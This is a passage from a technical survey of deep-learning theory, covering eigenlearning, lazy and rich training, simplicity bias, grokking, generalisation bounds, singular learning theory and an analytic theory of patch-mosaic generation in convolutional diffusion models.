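The eigenvalues also determine how well a network can learn each pattern from a limited number of examples. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) defines the learnability of a pattern as the average, over all inputs, of the correct output times the network's learned output. An eigenfunction of the kernel is the version of an eigenvector that covers all possible inputs. Its learnability runs from 0 (nothing learned) to 1 (fully learned).

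They proved that the learnabilities of any complete set of perpendicular patterns add up to exactly *n*, the number of training examples, or to less if there is a ridge penalty. A different architecture can divide this total differently but can't increase it, so a kernel that makes one pattern easier to learn must make others harder. The result is similar to the no-free-lunch theorems but sharper, because it averages over one set of patterns instead of every possible function.

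Without a ridge penalty, the share that goes to pattern *i* is approximately

*L*ᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

where κ is the number that makes the shares add up to *n*. If the true function contains pattern *i* with weight *v*ᵢ and the labels have no noise, the expected squared error on new inputs is

[*n* / (*n* − Σ*L*ᵢ²)] × Σ(1 − *L*ᵢ)²*v*ᵢ²

Suppose a kernel has ten patterns with eigenvalue 1 and ten with eigenvalue 0.01, and there are ten training examples. Then κ = 0.1, and the learnabilities are 10/11 for the first group and 1/11 for the second. If the true function is a single pattern from the first group, with weight 1, the predicted test error is 0.05. If it comes from the second group, the predicted error is 5, compared with 1 for a model that always outputs 0. The network does worse because it fits the hard pattern with a mixture of easier ones.

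The budget is a theorem, but the error formula relies on an unproven assumption that random Gaussian features can replace the kernel's features. Simon, Dickens and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the results of trained networks that had four hidden layers of 500 units. The two agreed well, both on artificial problems and on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

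The theory gives another reason why parity is hard. For the kernel of a fully connected network and an odd number *d* of bits, the learnability of parity is at most *n*/2^(*d*−1). With 21 bits, reducing the squared error from 1 to 0.25 takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs.

Early in training, adding examples barely changes the test error, because the network has not had time to learn the patterns with small eigenvalues. Once the network fits the training set, only more data can reduce the test error further. This explains an earlier observation that networks trained for the same number of steps perform similarly even when their training sets differ greatly in size, unless a set is so small that the network has already fitted it.

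### Lazy and rich training

The kernel theory assumes that the kernel stays fixed, which the network built from squares, *w*ⱼ = *u*ⱼ² − *v*ⱼ², can either satisfy or violate. Its kernel is

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = Σⱼ 4(*u*ⱼ² + *v*ⱼ²)*x*ⱼ*x*′ⱼ

and at the start it gives both inputs the same weight. When all parameters start at 10, training on the single example (1, 2) with output 5 changes these weights by less than 0.01%. When they start at 0.01, the kernel ends up giving the second input about 160 times as much weight as the first. The first run is lazy, because the network fits the data with the kernel it started with. The second is rich, because training changes the kernel itself.

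The same contrast appears in ordinary networks. In their 2026 survey of deep-learning theory, Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment by Chizat and colleagues (2019) in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the network's output by a large factor, the weights hardly moved while the loss fell. When they multiplied it by a small factor, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three units. Width matters too, but a very wide network can be lazy or rich depending on how its output scales with width.

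In the lazy regime, the hidden layers never adapt to the task. If the correct output depends on only one of a thousand directions in the input, a kernel fixed before training gives that direction no special weight, so much of the network's learnability goes to the others. A network in the rich regime can enlarge its weights along the useful direction and learn from fewer examples. Simon and colleagues note that kernel theory therefore often overestimates how much data a network needs. The theory may be more accurate for fine-tuning, which recent evidence suggests is nearly linear.

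### Deep linear networks

Deep linear networks are a case of rich training that theorists can solve. Such a network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step between them. It can represent only linear functions, but its output is not linear in its parameters. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how a network with two weight matrices learns.

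They split the relationship between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, and its strength *s* measures how strongly the two go together in the data. If *u* is the part of the mode that the network has learned, then with very small steps

τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

where τ is one over the learning rate. The factor *u* appears because each layer's gradient is proportional to the weights in the other layer. Learning is slow at first because *u* is small, speeds up as it grows, and slows down again as *u* approaches *s*. Starting from *u*₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

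*u*(*t*) = *s* exp(2*st*/τ) / [exp(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*u*₀]

The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/*s*, so the network learns stronger modes earlier. The table shows how much of two modes such a network has learned, with τ = 1 and *u*₀ = 0.001. The last column is for a network with a single weight matrix that starts at zero, which follows τ d*u*/d*t* = *s* − *u*.

| Time | Two matrices, *s* = 4 | Two matrices, *s* = 1 | One matrix, any *s* |
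|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 98% | 2% | 78% |
| 2 | Over 99% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | Over 99% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | Over 99% | 75% | 98% |

Both networks can represent the same functions, but only the one with two matrices learns the modes one after the other. If training stopped at time 1.5, that network would have learned nearly all of the strong mode and almost none of the weak one.

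The solution requires uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights aligned with the modes. Saxe and colleagues found that it was still a good approximation for small random starting weights. They also trained a nonlinear network on 32 items whose features followed a family tree. Its learning curves were similar, though they warn that the similarity probably depends on the problem. According to Simon and colleagues, later work found that smaller starting weights, more layers and weight decay all strengthen the tendency to learn a few modes at a time.

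### Simple statistics before complex ones

In real data, simplicity can also refer to the statistics that a network uses. The simplest are averages, such as the mean brightness of each pixel in photographs of ships. Covariances, which record how pairs of pixels vary together, are more complex, and statistics of three or more pixels are more complex still. The distributional simplicity bias is the claim that networks learn to use these statistics in order, from simplest to most complex. Refinetti and colleagues (2023) tested it by training networks on artificial datasets that approximated the real data more and more closely. Early in training, these networks did about as well on real data as networks trained on it.

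Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training on real images and testing on artificial ones. In one test, they shifted the pixel values of each image to match the distribution of another class. A photograph of a dog adjusted to match goldfish has redder fur but still looks like a dog to a person. Between about 16 and 4,096 training steps, however, image classifiers tended to assign such images to the new class, most often at around step 512. They stopped doing so later in training.

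In another test, the researchers generated images that matched the means and covariances of each class in CIFAR-10 but were otherwise as random as possible. People can't see ships or frogs in these images, but networks classified them well early in training and then lost the ability. The previous test showed that changing the simple statistics changed a network's answer, and this one showed that removing the complex statistics did little harm early in training. Together, they are better evidence than a rising accuracy curve, which doesn't show which statistics a network is using.

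### Relying on the simplest cue

A network that learns a simple pattern first may never learn a complex one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which a simple feature and more complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. In one, every image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either half was enough to identify the class. After training the network, they randomised one kind of feature at a time and measured how well it still separated the classes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.00 is perfect.

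Randomising the complex features left the score at 1.00, while randomising the simple feature reduced it to about 0.5. The networks did not use the complex features at all. The result held for several architectures, including standard image classifiers, and for different optimisers and kinds of regularisation.

This may be because every gradient in gradient descent contains the error as a factor, so once a simple feature has removed the error, little gradient remains for learning anything else. The network built from squares behaves this way when its parameters start very small.

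A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. Suppose a hospital photographs all its malignant moles next to a ruler and none of its harmless ones. A network may learn to detect the ruler, which is simpler to recognise than a tumour. As with the pneumonia model, a test set from the same source won't reveal the mistake, and more photographs of the same kind won't correct it, because the presence or absence of a ruler predicts the diagnosis in all of them. The engineer needs photographs of malignant moles without a ruler or harmless moles with one.

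The experiment by Shah and colleagues is an extreme case, however. If the ruler were present in only 90% of the malignant cases, the remaining errors would still produce a gradient that pushes the network towards the real signs of disease. The simplest feature may also be the right one. An engineer has to know how simple each cue is for that architecture, and how well it predicts the training labels, to predict which cue a network will use.

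### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training set long before it generalises. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 for small algorithmic tasks such as modular arithmetic. Addition modulo 97 works like adding hours on a 97-hour clock, and there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 sums of two numbers. A network trained on some of these sums may at first answer only those correctly, then learn to answer almost all of the 9,409 after much more training.

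This is hard to reconcile with purely lazy training, because a linearised network stops changing once its training error, and therefore its gradient, reaches zero. One explanation, which *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) credits to Kumar and colleagues (2023), is that training starts lazy and becomes rich. Under this explanation, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, the initial kernel fits the training set but generalises poorly, and the network later develops features that suit the task. In modular addition, researchers can see components of the final method building up before the test accuracy jumps.

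*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) revises this account. It finds that the features improve slowly throughout training, with no abrupt switch between regimes, but the final layer stays fitted to the training examples until the features are good enough to generalise.

The main rival explanation concerns the size of the weights. According to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), a memorising solution needs larger weights than a structured one, and weight decay gradually moves the network towards the structured solution. If so, grokking should occur only at intermediate strengths of decay. When decay is very weak, the move takes longer than any practical training run, and when it is very strong, the network never memorises the training set.

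Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, since *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives grokking without it in a solvable model. In that model, the delay depends on the starting values, the signal strength and the ratio of examples to dimensions. The network may already have learned the useful feature while leftover effects of fitting irrelevant ones keep its test accuracy low. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) finds that the size of the weights often changes along with grokking but that its causal role remains unclear. Zhou and colleagues (2024) propose that grokking results from a mismatch between the frequencies in the training and test data, according to *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026).

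These explanations may apply to different cases, and some are compatible. For example, weight decay shrinks the weights, which usually shrinks the scale of the output and makes training richer, so weight decay could cause the move from lazy to rich training. A delayed jump in test accuracy is therefore weak evidence for any one mechanism. To tell the mechanisms apart, an experimenter has to measure the features and the weights during the delay, or change the output scale and the weight decay separately.

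### The order of learning in language models

For text, the counterpart of simple image statistics is the frequency of *n*-grams, which are sequences of *n* words. Belrose and colleagues proved that these frequencies correspond exactly to the means, covariances and higher statistics of text encoded as numbers. They tested the Pythia language models on random text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens or pairs. During training, the models' loss on this random text first fell and then rose, as it had for image classifiers. Later it fell again, because the models had learned to pick up the statistics of a new text while processing it.

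Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, followed the same progression in 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, the models' word probabilities most closely tracked the words' overall frequency, then 2-grams, and so on up to 5-grams, the longest sequences in the study. At the peak of the frequency phase, a formula based on word frequency, 5-grams and similarity of meaning to the context explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. After the first steps of training, the formula always explained at least half of the variation.

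To separate the effect of architecture from that of data, Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer, a recurrent network (RWKV) and a state-space model (Mamba) on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the three models' predictions had pairwise correlations of at least 0.93. The task and the data therefore seem to matter more than the architecture for this part of the order in which patterns are learned. The RWKV and Mamba models had fewer than 170 million parameters and trained on about two billion tokens, so the result may not extend to large models.

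Word statistics are little help in predicting when a model learns to do a task. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 tasks in models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded when each model first exceeded 80% accuracy on each task. The models learned copying early, then changing letter case, then changing the form of words, then translation. The rank correlation between two models' learning orders, which is 1 when the orders match exactly, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and was never below 0.64.

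Liu and colleagues also combined simple tasks, such as putting a verb in its "-ing" form and then writing it in capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than either part. They learned it before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. All three involved giving the first letter of a word, so a task that looks elementary to a person may not be so for a language model.

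The agreement between models depends on how one defines learning. The correlations dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, instead of a fixed score. They argue that a weak model can reach that fraction without being able to do the task. But using a fixed score may exaggerate the agreement, because all the tasks a model never mastered tied for last place, and the hardest tasks are likely to be the same for many models.

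## Why trained networks tend to be simple functions

A large network that learns simple patterns first can still end up fitting its data with an extremely complicated function if training continues. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this by training image classifiers to fit labels that contained no pattern. They kept the photographs in CIFAR-10 but replaced each label with a random pick from the ten classes, and left the training settings unchanged.

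A small Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters memorised a random label for every training image. Its accuracy on test images was 9.78%, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted every training image, but its test accuracy was 85.75%. Training took only slightly longer with random labels. Other architectures gave similar results, and the networks could even memorise labels for images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network memorised about 95% of a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

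The learning algorithm was the same in both runs, and so was its hypothesis class. The size of the class therefore cannot explain why one run generalised and the other did not. Classical guarantees depend on exactly this kind of quantity. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well the functions *h* in a class *H* can match random labels σᵢ, each equal to 1 or −1:

average over σ of the maximum over *h* in *H* of (1/*n*) Σᵢ σᵢ*h*(*x*ᵢ)

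If the functions return 1 or −1, a class that can fit any labels gets the maximum score of 1, so the guarantee allows any test error. The usual precautions against overfitting do not explain the result either. Weight decay and random cropping together raised Inception's test accuracy on the true labels only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

### Guarantees for a single function

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory. His penalised polynomial, raised to the 150th order, also fits pure noise perfectly, yet it gives a sensible curve when the data have a pattern. A model's ability to fit noise therefore does not show how it will fit structured data.

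The formal version of Wilson's argument is a bound that is decades old. Before seeing the data, choose a prior *P*, which gives each function *h* a weight so that the weights add up to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*]

The bound depends on the weight of the function that training returned, not on the size of the class. One common choice gives a function the weight 2⁻ᵇ if its compressed description takes *b* bits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with δ = 0.05, a network that fits all of them and compresses to 10,000 bits has an error of at most 26% on new images. Recording 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and a network that has memorised them will almost certainly need about that many too. The bound is then 107%, which is useless. The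 bound therefore distinguishes the two runs, which Rademacher complexity cannot do. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used bounds of this kind to guarantee an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

Wilson explains double descent in a similar way. As engineers add parameters to a model, its test error often falls, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. A model near that size has few ways to fit the data exactly. A larger model has more, including simpler ones, so a preference for simple functions can have more effect.

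Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, think this leaves a gap. The classical theorems link the capacity of a whole class to generalisation, whatever the data. The simplicity of a single function depends on the language used to describe it, since a different encoding can make a long description short. They know of no equally general theorem that links the simplicity of individual functions to generalisation. The bound with a prior does hold for single functions, but it is tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to have large prior weights, which is an assumption about the data. The world may produce simple patterns, or people may collect and arrange data in ways that create them. They discuss both ideas without endorsing either.

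A network's compressed size is known only after training, so the bound certifies that particular network but does not explain why the algorithm returned a compressible function instead of one of the many others that fit the data. Researchers have proposed two main causes: the shape of the parameter space, which depends on the architecture, and the optimiser.

### Simple functions take up more parameter space

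Many weight settings can produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Take a network with two inputs and ten hidden units. Each unit has three incoming weights, one for each input and one for a constant, and one outgoing weight. Suppose every weight must be −1, 0 or 1. If a function needs only one hidden unit, that unit's four weights are fixed and the other nine outgoing weights must be zero. The remaining 27 weights can take any values because they don't affect the output, so the function has at least 3²⁷ settings, or about 7.6 trillion. If a function needs all ten units, each with its own exact weights, its settings differ only in the order of the units, so it has 10! settings, or about 3.6 million. Random weights would therefore produce the one-unit function at least two million times as often as the ten-unit function.

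Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2019) looked for this effect in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They drew random weights for small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and found that some functions came up repeatedly, and that these had short descriptions. There are 2¹²⁸ possible yes-or-no functions of such inputs, about 3 × 10³⁸, so repeats would almost never occur if all were equally likely.

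In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, Mingard and colleagues (2021) asked whether training behaves like such random draws. They compared the probability that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches, would find a given function with the probability that random weights that fit the training data would produce it. The two were strongly correlated. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the comparison uses an approximation that requires infinitely wide networks.

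*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), a later paper by Mingard and colleagues, connects these volumes to the bound with a prior. If *P*(*h*) is the probability that random weights produce *h*, a function that occupies a large volume of parameter space has a large *P*(*h*) and so a strong guarantee. The architecture and the distribution of the weights then determine *P*, which removes some of the arbitrariness that Sterkenburg and colleagues object to. The guarantee is still useful only if a function with a large volume fits the data.

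Not every architecture favours simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues (2024) examined networks with random weights and found that the preference depends on components such as ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With other components, random weights tend to produce complicated functions. An engineer could in principle check this for a proposed architecture before training it.

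Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turned the counting argument into a theorem for ReLU networks with continuous weights. They consider an algorithm that picks a weight setting at random from all those that fit the training data, in a network of width *W* and depth *D*. If a smaller network of width *w* and depth *d* can explain the data, then apart from constants and logarithms, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most about

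*wdWD*/*n*

Suppose the large network has width 1,000 and depth 10, and the small one has width 10 and depth 2. The large network has about nine million weights, but *wdWD* is only 200,000. The algorithm does not search for simple functions, but it usually finds a function that generalises because such functions account for most of the settings that fit the training data. A weaker guarantee holds when some training labels are wrong, even though the network has to memorise those labels. Nobody could run this algorithm on a large network, and the theorem does not apply to gradient descent.

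### Changing or removing the optimiser

If the optimiser is the main cause of simplicity, replacing it should damage generalisation. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping and colleagues (2022) computed each gradient from the whole training set instead of random batches. Wilson reports that large residual networks did nearly as well this way as with SGD. But the researchers also added an explicit penalty, so the experiment shows that whatever benefit random batches bring can be replaced, not that networks don't need it. The method was also still a form of gradient descent.

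In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, researchers trained VGG13, an image classifier, with a wider range of optimisers: 11 gradient methods and two others, one of which chooses its direction by solving least-squares problems. All 13 networks generalised far better than a linear model. The researchers attribute this largely to the shape of the loss landscape, though they acknowledge differences between the optimisers. However, a linear model is a weak baseline, and all these methods still change the weights step by step to lower the loss.

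In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained small networks on a toy problem to fit 11 training examples but fail on five test examples. The networks could do this, so bad solutions exist, but ordinary training did not find them. To test whether gradients were responsible for avoiding bad solutions, they used guess and check, an algorithm that draws random weights until a network labels every training example correctly. On very small training sets, its test accuracy was comparable to that of SGD.

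Guess and check works only on very small problems. With two classes and *n* training examples, a random function fits all the labels with probability 1/2ⁿ. That is one in 65,536 for 16 examples, but about one in 10³⁰ for 100. Random networks can fit the labels more often than this when their bias suits the data, but the number of guesses needed still grows exponentially with *n*.

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison on 16 training images of the handwritten digits 0 and 7, with 2,000 networks per method. When the starting weights were drawn evenly between −1 and 1, as in the original study, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales the starting weights to each layer's width, SGD rose to 96.3%. Guess and check did not benefit, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks does not change the predicted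 class.

The original starting weights were so large that they made a network's outputs large. By the time the network classified every training image correctly, its loss was low and the gradients were tiny, so training almost stopped. The boundary between the classes then stayed close to some of the training images. Peleg and Hein conclude that the earlier study had compared random networks with poorly trained ones.

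Their results are still consistent with a large role for the architecture. Guessing would score about 50%, and random networks that fitted 16 images scored almost 33 points higher without an optimiser. Well-tuned SGD added another 13.5 points. A second gain this large contradicts the strong form of the volume argument, which holds that nearly all the settings that fit the data generalise as well as those SGD finds. Wilson endorses this form and cites the original study for it. If it were true, guess and check would also have scored about 96%.

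Peleg and Hein also made the networks wider and deeper. Extra width improved the networks trained by SGD but hardly affected the random ones, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Extra depth made both kinds worse, which they attribute to the architecture, though they do not claim that depth is always harmful. They saw the same main results in fully connected networks and a small residual network, but all the tasks had two classes and few examples.

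### Width and depth in a solvable case

Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has 1 in the top left corner, 2 in the top right and bottom left, and a missing fourth entry. If each row must be a multiple of the other, the missing entry is 4. Matrices with such repeated structure have low rank. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studied larger problems of this kind, in which a network represents the unknown matrix as a product of weight matrices.

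They proved that guess and check gets worse as these networks become wider, until it does no better than a single random draw made without using the data. With random weights and very wide layers, the entries of the product become almost independent. In the small example, selecting the draws with the right three entries would give no information about the fourth. Gradient descent from small starting weights does well on such problems, so here the optimiser is necessary.

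Alexander and colleagues proved that, for linear networks with suitably normalised weights, guess and check tends towards perfect generalisation as depth grows. Peleg and Hein saw the opposite effect of depth in their image classifiers, but Alexander and colleagues suggest that other factors may have affected those experiments.

The result on width is consistent with that of Madhow and Wang, whose bound also grows with *W*. With a fixed number of examples, their bound becomes useless once the network is wide enough. When data are plentiful relative to width, parameter volume can therefore favour functions that generalise, but it may not help otherwise. Modern networks are often very wide, and nobody has measured how much of their generalisation comes from volume.

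### Singular learning theory

The volume arguments so far apply only to weight settings that fit the data exactly. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory also compares settings with different losses. It studies Bayesian learning, which produces a probability distribution over all weight settings. Each setting starts with a prior probability, and the data then reduce the probability of settings with a high loss.

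The theory measures the complexity of a solution by its learning coefficient, λ. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum falls roughly as ε to the power λ. If the loss is *w*² for a single weight *w*, these settings lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is ½. If the loss is *w*⁴, the range shrinks only as ε to the power ¼, so λ is ¼. At ε = 0.0001, the second range is ten times as wide as the first. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. In a classical model in which every parameter matters, λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it is usually lower.

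The probability of a region around a solution depends on its free energy, which for a large number of examples *n* is approximately

*nL* + λ log *n*

Here *L* is the average loss per example at the solution, and the logarithm is natural. Lower free energy means higher probability. The loss term grows in proportion to *n* and the complexity term only as log *n*, so a simple but less accurate solution can be the most probable when *n* is small but not when *n* is large.

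Suppose that a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a learning coefficient 10 higher, which is equivalent to 20 more parameters in a classical model. The complex solution is favoured when 0.01*n* is greater than 10 log *n*, which happens above about *n* = 9,100. The odds change abruptly around this point, from about 19,000 to one in favour of the simple solution at 8,000 examples to about 2,700 to one in favour of the complex one at 10,000. These figures ignore smaller terms in the free energy, which could shift the crossing point.

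Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point rather than calculating these probabilities, so it may never reach the most probable region. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that stochastic gradient descent need not find the settings that Bayesian learning favours, but argues that the theory has still been a useful guide. It cites a study by Carroll and colleagues of small transformers trained to infer a linear relationship from examples in their input. During training, these networks first approached a solution that generalised, then moved to one that memorised the training tasks and had a higher estimated learning coefficient.

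This resembles the Bayesian prediction if more training steps have the same effect as more examples. No theorem shows that they do in general, and other explanations also predict that networks learn simple solutions first. The formula therefore shows that a preference for simplicity can outweigh a small difference in loss, but *n* = 9,100 does not predict when a training run will switch.

### Measures that disagree

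Researchers who agree that networks prefer simple functions may have different measures in mind.

| Measure | What counts as simple | What the measure depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | A short program or compressed file | The programming language or encoding |
| Frequency | Slow variation across the inputs | The scale and arrangement of the inputs |
| Parameter norm | Small weights | How the network represents the function |
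| Sensitivity | Few changes in the answer when one input changes | The choice of input variables |
| Learning coefficient | A large volume of nearby settings with almost the same loss | The architecture and the data distribution |

The function sin(1000*x*) has a very short description but varies rapidly. A sum of twenty slow waves with arbitrary ten-digit coefficients varies slowly, but its coefficients alone take 200 digits to write down. Parity also has a short program, so judging by description length, it should be easy to learn. This is true for recurrent networks, but parity's high sensitivity makes it hard for transformers.

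The number of parameters is also an unreliable measure of simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(α*x*), which have one adjustable parameter, α. By choosing α, one can split arbitrarily large sets of suitably placed points into two groups in any way, so this class of curves is infinitely complex by the standard classical measure of capacity. A complicated labelling may require an α with very many digits, which makes the description long despite the single parameter.

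Even two networks that compute the same function can have different parameter norms. A ReLU unit with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 has the same effect as one with weights of 10 and 0.1, but the sum of squares is 2 for the first and 100.01 for the second. Common measures of flatness, the opposite of sharpness, can also differ between networks that compute the same function. Wilson accepts that it is easy to construct flatter solutions that do not generalise better, but he thinks there are good reasons why flatness often helps. One is that flatter solutions are easier to compress.

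Rescaling the weights in this way doesn't change the learning coefficient. But as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note, the coefficient depends on the distribution that generates the data, so the same network can be simple for one task and complex for another. It also depends on the particular solution and the architecture, so you can't calculate it from the function alone.

Some of these measures predict what training will find under stated conditions. In an overparameterised linear model, gradient descent started from zero finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, and low sensitivity helps predict which functions transformers learn. But no one has established a general measure of simplicity that deep learning minimises. Simon and colleagues write that there is still "no unified scientific framework" to explain why deep learning works. So anyone who claims that training will favour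 one model over another because it is simpler, as some do when arguing about deceptive AI systems, has to name a measure and give evidence that it applies to the architecture, optimiser and data in question.

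## Predicting a diffusion model's images from its architecture

For one family of image generators, much of what a trained network produces can be calculated from the training images and two constraints on the architecture. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (first posted in December 2024), Kamb and Ganguli (2025) used these to work out which image a network would generate from a given pattern of random noise. They didn't read the network's weights, but they did use its outputs to set one quantity.

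### From noise to image

A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual destruction of images. During training, the algorithm mixes each training image *x* with random noise:

*z* = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · noise

The number *a* runs from 1, which leaves the image clean, to 0, which leaves only noise. The network estimates the noise from the noisy image *z* and the noise level. Training minimises the squared error of this estimate.

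Many combinations of image and noise could have produced the same *z*. The estimate with the lowest expected error is the average of the noise over all of them, weighted by how probable each combination is. Dividing this average by −√(1 − *a*) gives the score, which is the direction in which the probability of noisy images rises fastest. It points roughly from the noise towards the data.

To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise and raises *a* in small steps. At each step it moves the image slightly in the direction of the score and rescales it. The version Kamb and Ganguli used adds no further randomness, so the starting noise determines the final picture. They could therefore give the same noise to a formula and to a trained network, and compare the two pictures pixel by pixel.

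### Why a perfect score only copies

For a finite training set, the best possible score has an exact formula:

score(*z*) = Σᵢ *W*ᵢ (√*a* *x*ᵢ − *z*) / (1 − *a*)

Here *W*ᵢ is the probability that *z* is a noisy version of training image *x*ᵢ. It is proportional to exp(−‖*z* − √*a* *x*ᵢ‖² / 2(1 − *a*)), so the training images closest to *z* get the largest weights. Each term in the sum pulls *z* towards one training image.

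Suppose the training set consists of two one-pixel images, with values 1 and −1, and the noisy pixel is 0.5. When *a* = 0.01, the probability that the pixel came from the first image is about 53%, so the two pulls nearly cancel. When *a* = 0.9, the odds in favour of the first image are about 13,000 to one. Moving towards an image also raises its weight, which strengthens its pull. By the end, a single training image has all the weight, and the program outputs that image. In a picture with thousands of pixels, the evidence from each pixel adds up, so one image usually gets nearly all the weight very early.

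A network that minimised its training objective perfectly would only reproduce its training images. Any model that generates new images has failed to reach that minimum, and a theory of those images has to explain how it failed. Universal approximation doesn't explain this, because a large enough network could come arbitrarily close to the score function that reproduces the training images.

### A local view and one rule for every position

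A purely convolutional network computes each output pixel from nearby pixels only, and it applies the same rule at every position. Kamb and Ganguli looked for the function that comes closest to the perfect score, in squared error, among all functions that obey these two constraints.

Such a function is a rule that assigns a pull to every possible patch of noisy pixels. The pull for one patch doesn't restrict the pull for another, so one can find the best value for each patch separately. Under squared error, this is the average of the perfect score at the central pixel over all the cases in which the patch could occur, in any noisy training image and at any position. The average works out as

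pull on pixel *p* = Σ_q *V*_q (√*a* *c*_q − *z*_p) / (1 − *a*)

The sum runs over every patch *q* of the chosen size in the training set, *c*_q is the central pixel of that patch, and *z*_p is the current value of pixel *p*. The weight *V*_q is the probability that the noisy patch around *p* came from *q*. It has the same exponential form as *W*ᵢ but compares only the pixels inside the patch.

The copying score uses one set of weights for the whole picture, whereas here every pixel has its own. Two distant pixels can therefore move towards different training images. Kamb and Ganguli also solved the problem with each constraint on its own:

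| Constraints on the score function | What the best such function generates |
|---|---|
| None | Training images |
| Same rule at every position | Training images, possibly shifted |
| Local view | Patches from different training images, each in its original position |
| Both | Patches from different training images, in any position |

Most convolutional networks surround the image with zeros, which indicate how close a patch is to the border. The formula therefore compares corner patches only with corner patches, edge patches with matching edge patches, and interior patches with interior ones.

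### Patchworks and three-legged trousers

Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process settles, each pixel in the final picture has the same value as the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles the pixel's surroundings. They call such a picture a patch mosaic.

The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. The copying score can generate only those two images. The local formula allows any picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 block around it. Vertical stripes meet this condition if each is at least two pixels wide, because at least six of the nine pixels in each block then match the centre pixel. For 32 × 32 pictures that wrap around at the edges, vertical stripes alone give 4,870,846 such pictures, including the two training images.

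The theory also predicts a familiar fault in generated images, the wrong number of arms, legs or fingers. Late in the process, the patches that best describe the trained networks are less than about five pixels wide. Part of the picture can then become a trouser leg regardless of how many legs are forming outside its patch. Kamb and Ganguli trained networks on FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The networks generated trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. Given the same noise, the formula often produced the same faults. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because a theory that only described realistic clothes would not have predicted the extra legs.

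### The test on trained networks

Kamb and Ganguli trained two convolutional architectures on four datasets. Their ResNet had eight layers, and each output pixel could depend on a window of at most 17 × 17 pixels. Their U-Net shrank the image in stages and then enlarged it, so its window could cover an entire 32 × 32 picture. For each combination of architecture and dataset, they generated 100 pictures and calculated *r*² for each, which is 1 when the formula accounts for all the variation between the pixels of the network's picture. The table gives the medians, with the copying score as a baseline.

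| Dataset | ResNet, local formula | ResNet, copying score | U-Net, local formula | U-Net, copying score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
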